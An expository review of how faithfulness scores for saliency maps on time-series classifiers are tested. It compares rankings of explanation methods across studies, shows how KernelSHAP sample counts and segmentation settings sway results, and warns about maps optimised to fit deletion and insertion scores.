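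One study judged saliency maps both by eye and with numerical scores, and found that explanation methods including Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME systematically failed to give useful results for latent features. The tests also included real recordings of machine bearings with known latent patterns.

Several of the networks had learned these classes very well. *What about the Latent Space?* reports that a TCN reached an accuracy of 96% for frequency, 98% for phase and almost 100% for amplitude, so the problem there was not a failure to learn. Other results need more caution, because a map of a network that hasn't learned the task may fail to mark the signal and still be faithful. A standard recurrent network was right only 52% of the time for phase, and a convolutional network only 62% of the time for the distinctive stretches.

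A scattered or uniform map of a hum could also be faithful, since the network may use every part of the recording, but an engineer would learn very little from it. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, argue more generally that features such as the dominant frequency are hard to show in the time domain in a way that users can easily understand. In such cases, the map is uninformative as much because of its format as because of the method that produced it.

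Schröder and colleagues suggest extracting the relevant features first. An engineer who suspects that frequency matters can convert each recording into the strengths of its frequencies, train the network on those, and calculate relevance for them. The planted signal then has a known location again, at 10 or 12 cycles per second, so precision and recall are meaningful. However, the results apply only to the new network, not to one that receives the original recording.

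If engineers don't know what to extract, Schröder and colleagues recommend counterfactual explanations, which show a similar series that the network assigns to the other class. In their simulations, comparing the two series revealed a difference in amplitude or phase. Counterfactuals don't assign relevance to time points, so overlap and deletion scores don't apply to them directly.

### Expert annotation

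For real recordings, the closest equivalent to a planted region is an expert's annotation. In the right bundle branch block example, the network seems to have relied on one ECG lead, whereas cardiologists use several. This difference would distort a score based on the overlap between the saliency map and the expert's annotation.

Suppose a cardiologist marks 60 readings in each of three leads, but the network uses only the 60 in one lead. If the cardiologist's marks are the ground truth, a faithful map that marks only those 60 readings has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.5. A map that marks all 180 readings has a perfect F1, even though the network doesn't use two thirds of them.

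The makers of synthetic data also know that everything outside the planted region is noise. A cardiologist annotates the signs that medicine has found useful, but other parts of the recording may contain information about the condition too. A network could legitimately learn to use those parts, so even low precision is weaker evidence against a map than it is with synthetic data.

The annotation is more useful for judging the network once there is independent reason to trust the map. Turbé and colleagues use it this way, and note that comparing the map with the annotation can help predict how a model will perform in practice and reveal biases or misleading correlations. For example, a hospital might worry that a network relying on one lead would fail if that electrode came loose, even if that lead is a medically sensible one to use.

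The hospital doesn't need a cardiologist to test whether the model relies on the lead that the map marks. It can keep that lead and replace the other eleven, then restore those eleven and replace the marked lead. If the map is right, the prediction should stay about the same after the first change and change sharply after the second. The usual doubts about replacement values apply, but because the test replaces whole leads, neighbouring readings in the same lead can't make up for the ones it removes.

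## Can the scores decide which explanation method is best?

Researchers mostly use these scores to rank explanation methods. Turbé and colleagues name Shapley Value Sampling the best of six methods because it had the highest top AUC in eight of nine combinations of network and dataset. An engineer who adopts the method on that basis assumes the ranking also holds for other networks, recordings and scores.

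### How stable are the rankings?

The top of the ranking changes less than the middle. *InterpretTime* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, used three different synthetic data sets and a slightly different normalisation. Shapley Value Sampling had the highest average for the CNN and the Bi-LSTM, and Integrated Gradients narrowly beat it for the Transformer (0.883 against 0.879). DeepLIFT tied for second on the CNN, almost level with Shapley Value Sampling, but came fifth of six on the CNN with synthetic data in the published version.

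The best choice also depends on the type of network, as Wei and colleagues found on 20 public data sets.

### One method with different settings

Even a single explanation method has settings that can change its score. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) used Shapley Value Sampling throughout and varied two of its settings. The first was how to divide a recording into segments, each of which gets a single relevance value. They compared seven methods that split the recording where they detect a change with one that cuts it into equal lengths. The second setting was the reference input, which was either all zeros or the average training recording.

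The five data sets contain hand movements from the GunPoint collection, accelerometer gestures, eye movements, the brightness of stars, and a weightlifting exercise. The recordings are 150 to 4,767 time steps long. The classifiers were a ResNet, MiniRocket, a random forest, and QUANT, which summarises intervals of the series and passes the results to decision trees. Papadeas and colleagues scored the maps with AUC-Difference and, using four kinds of replacement, with the top AUC and the F1-style score.

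None of these choices made much difference for most combinations of data and classifier. Papadeas and colleagues therefore recommend equal segments, which take no computation to find, and conclude that the number of segments matters more than where the boundaries are.

The star data were an exception. Three of the segmentation algorithms divided these recordings into a mix of very long and very short pieces. With the ResNet and a reference of zeros, these three scored lower than the others when the test used noise matched to the whole data set, but higher when it used the data set's mean. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests would have reached a conclusion that the other test reversed.

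Segments of unequal length also need a correction. If every point gets the full relevance of its segment, a long segment with a slightly higher total ranks above a short one with much more relevance per point. Papadeas and colleagues instead divide each segment's relevance equally among its points. This raised the scores in most cases with unequal segments and made almost no difference with equal ones.

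The correction helps partly because the top AUC measures the score drop against the number of points deleted. Suppose that in a 100-point recording, a 60-point segment contributes 0.5 to the normalised score drop and a 10-point segment contributes 0.4. If the drop grows evenly within each segment, deleting the long one first gives a top AUC of 0.49, and deleting the short one first gives 0.68, even though the estimated relevance of each segment is the same in both cases.

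The top AUC and the F1-style score agreed in every case that Papadeas and colleagues examined, but AUC-Difference sometimes disagreed with both. For MiniRocket on GunPoint, the reference of zeros scores better than the average recording on the top AUC but worse on AUC-Difference. With the average recording as the reference, accuracy dipped slightly during the deletion test and then rose again, while the probability of the predicted class hardly moved, so the top AUC was close to zero.

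Two differences between the tests could explain this. The top AUC deletes only points with positive relevance, which may not be enough to change the prediction. This study's version of AUC-Difference ranks points by absolute relevance and replaces them with the average recording of another class, which can add evidence for that class. Neither result is clearly correct.

For MiniRocket on the weightlifting data, zeros did better as the reference with two of the four replacements, and the average recording did better with the other two. The average also did better on AUC-Difference, so Papadeas and colleagues chose it by majority. Choosing this way assumes that the tests are equally good and don't share the same faults.

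The researchers suspect that the top AUC and F1-style score may be reliable only for deep networks, because training with noise made the other classifiers less accurate in preliminary tests. The ResNet's conflicting results on the star data don't contradict this, because the researchers trained that network without noise too. But they didn't test a network trained with noise, so we can't conclude that noise would have removed the conflict.

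### Rankings on clinical models

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared explanation methods on the hospital records in MIMIC-IV. The three tasks were to predict death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task they trained a Transformer, a recurrent network called StageNet, and StageAttn, which is StageNet with an added attention layer, for a total of nine combinations of model and task. They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples.

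They ran the usual deletion test, which they call comprehensiveness, and measured sufficiency, which they define as the fall in probability after removing the features a method marks as irrelevant. Their overall score is

comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

Like the F1-style score, it rewards a large fall in the first case and a small one in the second.

The highest-ranked method, Hila Chefer's, weights a network's attention maps by their gradients. It works only on networks with attention, so the comparison covers just six combinations. Chefer's method beat Integrated Gradients in four of them and each of the other methods in at least five. Fan and colleagues conclude that attention is an efficient and faithful basis for explanations when used properly. However, the lead over Integrated Gradients is weak evidence, because six coin tosses give at least four heads about a third of the time.

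Fan and colleagues suggest that Chefer's method did less well for the Transformer on length of stay because the network had learned the task badly. The Transformer's accuracy was 24%, compared with 59% for StageNet. But a faithful map should explain an inaccurate model just as well as an accurate one, so the Transformer's low accuracy doesn't excuse the method's weaker result.

They also recommend adding attention layers to recurrent networks, because StageAttn predicted about as well as StageNet. That is true for death and length of stay. For ketoacidosis, the ordinary F1 score of the predictions fell from 0.168 with StageNet to 0.057 with StageAttn, although other measures hardly changed or improved slightly.

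According to the paper, KernelSHAP and LIME are both too slow for clinical time series. Explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality data would take an estimated 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME. The paper's speed ratios imply 40 to 50 hours for Integrated Gradients and about three hours for Chefer's method. These totals matter to a hospital auditing a model on all its patients, but a doctor with one patient would wait only about eight seconds for KernelSHAP.

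The study shares four methods with that of Turbé and colleagues, counting the random map as one. The table compares how often one method beat another in each study, using the top AUC for the older one and the product above for the newer.

| Comparison | Turbé and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients beats random | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Integrated Gradients beats DeepLIFT | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
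| Integrated Gradients beats KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT beats random | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT beats KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| KernelSHAP beats random | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Integrated Gradients performs well on two very different kinds of data, but the order of DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP changes between them. Fan and colleagues point out that the three times DeepLIFT scored worse than the random map were all on networks with attention, where later parts of the network can compensate for a disturbance in an earlier part. But DeepLIFT doesn't always do worse than random on such networks, since it beat the random map on all three of the older study's Transformers.

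### Why did KernelSHAP do so badly?

KernelSHAP and Shapley Value Sampling both estimate Shapley values, and in the older study Turbé and colleagues gave both the same reference, the average recording. Yet for the Transformer on synthetic data, Shapley Value Sampling scored 0.943 and KernelSHAP scored 0.362, below the random map's 0.407. Two accurate estimates of the same values would produce nearly the same map and score, so at least one of the estimates must have been poor. It was probably KernelSHAP's, because its score was close to the random map's.

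The likely cause is too few samples. Turbé and colleagues took both methods from Captum, Facebook's open-source library. Their methods section doesn't give the number of samples for KernelSHAP. Captum's documentation for *KernelShap* shows a default of 25 in the function's definition but 50 in the text below it. If they left the setting unchanged, KernelSHAP estimated 3,000 relevance values from 25 runs of the network.

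KernelSHAP fits its linear model by looking for relevances φᵢ that satisfy

output of sample j ≈ φ₀ + Σ zⱼᵢφᵢ

where zⱼᵢ is 1 if sample j kept reading i and 0 if it replaced it. With 25 samples there are 25 equations and 3,000 unknowns, so infinitely many sets of relevances fit perfectly. Captum fits the equations with a standard linear regression, which in this situation returns the solution with the smallest coefficients. Nothing makes that solution close to the true one.

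A simplified case shows how bad the estimate can be. Suppose the network just adds up contributions, only 200 of the 3,000 readings matter, all equally, and each sample keeps a random half of the readings. (The two planted waves cover 200 readings.) With n samples, the correlation between the estimated and correct maps is then about √(n/3,000). If half the estimates are positive, the first step of the deletion test overwrites the top 75 readings. The last column estimates how many of these 75 matter:

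| Samples | Correlation with the correct map | Readings that matter among the top 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0 | 5 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 14 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 38 |
| 750 | 0.50 | 66 |

With 25 samples, the map is barely better than a random one, even though the network in this example has no interactions and the regression makes no other error. The real method also draws many extreme samples. Under the rule in Captum's documentation, about 47% of samples for an input of this size either keep at most 30 readings or replace at most 30, so each can help distinguish only those few readings from the rest.

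The published scores fit this explanation. Across all nine combinations, KernelSHAP's top AUC is on average only 0.004 higher than the random map's. On FordA, whose recordings have a single channel of 500 readings, KernelSHAP beats the random map on all three networks, by an average of 0.028. On the other two data sets, which have several channels, it is on average 0.008 lower. We would expect this pattern if the same small number of samples were used for inputs of different sizes, but the actual number is unknown, so the explanation remains an inference.

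Shapley Value Sampling uses far more computation than KernelSHAP for the same number of samples. In Captum, each sample is a random order of all the inputs and takes about 3,000 runs of the network, one for each reading added. So 25 samples take about 75,000 runs, compared with 25 runs for KernelSHAP. Turbé and colleagues mention that Shapley Value Sampling required the most computation of the methods they tested. Comparing the two methods at an equal number of runs would show whether Shapley Value Sampling is also the better estimator.

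Other software would have given KernelSHAP a better chance. By default, Alibi, a library from the company Seldon, uses 2,048 samples plus two more for each input, according to Seldon's *KernelSHAP* page. For 3,000 inputs, that is 8,048 samples. The result is still an approximation, as Alibi's documentation explains, but the samples outnumber the unknowns. Captum's advice is to combine the inputs into a small number of groups. With 20 segments instead of 3,000 readings, even 25 samples would outnumber the unknowns.

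So a low score applies only to a method with the settings and input size tested. Shapley Value Sampling failed in the same way for Serramazza and colleagues on two classifiers until they grouped the readings into chunks.

The same caution applies to the clinical study. Fan and colleagues gave LIME 200 samples and found it the least reliable method, but they don't report results for LIME with more. They also don't report how many samples KernelSHAP used. It took 4.7 times as long as LIME, so if each sample took the same time in both methods, it may have used around 940. That could be one reason KernelSHAP did better in this study than in the older one.

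Settings may also explain differences between methods that don't sample subsets. On the CNN trained with heart recordings, DeepSHAP scored far higher than DeepLIFT, possibly because it used 50 random recordings from the test set as references, while DeepLIFT used only the average recording.

An evaluator can check for sampling error by running the same method twice with different random seeds. If the two maps of a recording disagree, at least one is a poor estimate, and a low score isn't evidence against the idea behind the method. The evaluator can then increase the number of samples until the maps agree.

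### Making maps to fit the score

A high score can also be misleading if the method resembles the test. Shapley Value Sampling replaces readings much as a deletion test does, and methods tend to score well when the test uses replacement values like their own.

The resemblance can go further, because a method can optimise the score directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) do this for image classifiers in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to produce saliency maps for it. The second network ranks the pixels of each training image, and the procedure keeps the top k pixels, for a random k, and masks the rest. The second network learns rankings that keep the classifier's output on the masked image close to its output on the original image.

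This works because the area under the insertion curve is the average result over all values of k, so testing one random k at a time gives the right area on average, without computing the whole curve. Selecting the top k pixels is normally an all-or-nothing step that gives a network no gradient to learn from, so Møller and colleagues add random numbers to the ranking and use a smooth approximation of the selection. They report that their maps have higher faithfulness scores than those of competing methods and take little time to produce. These results are for images and might not hold for time series.

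Optimising a measure is fine if the measure is valid. Forecasters, for example, train models to reduce forecasting error and then judge them by the same error on new data. If the insertion area measures fidelity, a method that increases that area on new images produces more faithful maps. Møller and colleagues state this condition explicitly. They assume that faithfulness, as these curves define it, is a desirable property of a map.

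To show that the ranking with the largest area is best at every size, they also have to assume that the best set of n features is always part of the best set of n + 1, which they call monotonicity. This fails if features work together. Suppose the output is 0.6 with reading A alone, 0.1 with B or C alone, 0.6 with A and either B or C, and 0.9 with B and C, whether or not A is included. The best single reading is then A, but the best pair is B and C, which leaves A out.

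| Order | One reading kept | Two kept | Three kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| B, C, A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

A is the best single reading, but the best pair is B and C, which together are enough for the full output. The first order has the larger area, but a reader who looked at its top two readings would miss this pair.

Optimisation can also exploit side effects of the replacement values. For example, a network might detect a faulty engine from either a long vibration or a single sharp spike. If a recording contains only the vibration, keeping one reading from a peak and setting everything else to zero creates a spike, so the network still predicts "fault". An optimised map could rank that reading first and get an almost perfect insertion score, even though the network originally relied on the vibration. A method designed without using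 the score might rank such a reading first by accident, but optimising for the score systematically favours it.

Møller and colleagues also report good results on other measures, which helps to some extent. The Minimal Deletion Set also relies on removing features. Average Sensitivity measures how stable a map is when the input changes slightly, but a stable map can still be wrong. Their maps also pass a test that randomises the classifier's weights, like the one Adebayo and colleagues used, but this shows only that the maps depend on the classifier. Scoring the maps with replacement values not used in the training would check for side effects more directly.

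### How did the scores themselves get tested?

Whether optimising a score is legitimate depends on whether the score is valid. Shapley Value Sampling does best on both of Turbé and colleagues' scores, but this agreement is weak evidence that the scores are valid, because the F1-style score includes the top AUC in its formula and uses the same deletions for it. Any fault in those deletions therefore affects both scores. Papadeas and colleagues also found that these two scores always agreed, while a differently built score sometimes disagreed with them.

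Another argument is that the same methods come out on top on the synthetic data and on the engine and heart recordings, which wouldn't happen if the scores were mostly noise. But we would also see this if the scores rewarded something other than fidelity on all three data sets, such as compact maps or a resemblance to the test.

The earlier InterpretTime study offers better evidence. Turbé and colleagues repeated the deletions by shuffling the time steps instead of overwriting them with noise, and Shapley Value Sampling and Integrated Gradients kept their lead. Shuffling preserves the recorded values, so the lead is less likely to have depended on the particular noise. The two tests could still share faults, since shuffling also breaks up the shape of a recording.

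In the ECG example, Shapley Value Sampling marked a feature that cardiologists also use. Turbé and colleagues present this as an illustration of how to use a validated method, but readers may easily take it as proof that the top-scoring method is the right one. That reading would bring back the human judgement that the scores were meant to avoid.

The example also couldn't have counted against the score. The map looked convincing where it agreed with the cardiologists. It differed from them by marking almost nothing outside a single lead, and Turbé and colleagues took that difference as information about the network. Both readings may be correct, but a test of the score would need a possible result that showed the score to be wrong.

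Turbé and colleagues had already shown in an earlier study that a saliency map can agree with an expert without getting a high deletion score. They used an index to measure how well each map matched the parts of a synthetic recording known to be informative. For the Bi-LSTM, the plain-gradient method Saliency had the best match on both data sets tested (0.916 and 0.930), but its deletion scores were only 0.539 and 0.583, compared with 0.825 and 0.749 for Shapley Value Sampling. They concluded that a human expert and a network may interpret the same data differently. If so, a match with cardiologists can't confirm the deletion score.

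A more informative test would use pairs of maps where the evaluator knows which one is worse. For example, the evaluator could take a map that stays the same when the method is rerun with a new random seed, then shuffle the relevance values of 10% of its points, then 20%, and so on. A valid score should fall as more points are shuffled. The size of the fall would also show how large a difference between two methods' scores has to be to be meaningful.

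Networks with disconnected inputs allow a similar test. Overwriting a disconnected channel can't change the output, so a map that ranks its readings first should have a smaller area under the deletion curve. Deletion scores should pass this test easily. Other readings affect the output only because overwriting them creates a new pattern. It is harder to test how the scores treat these readings, because the network does respond to the change.
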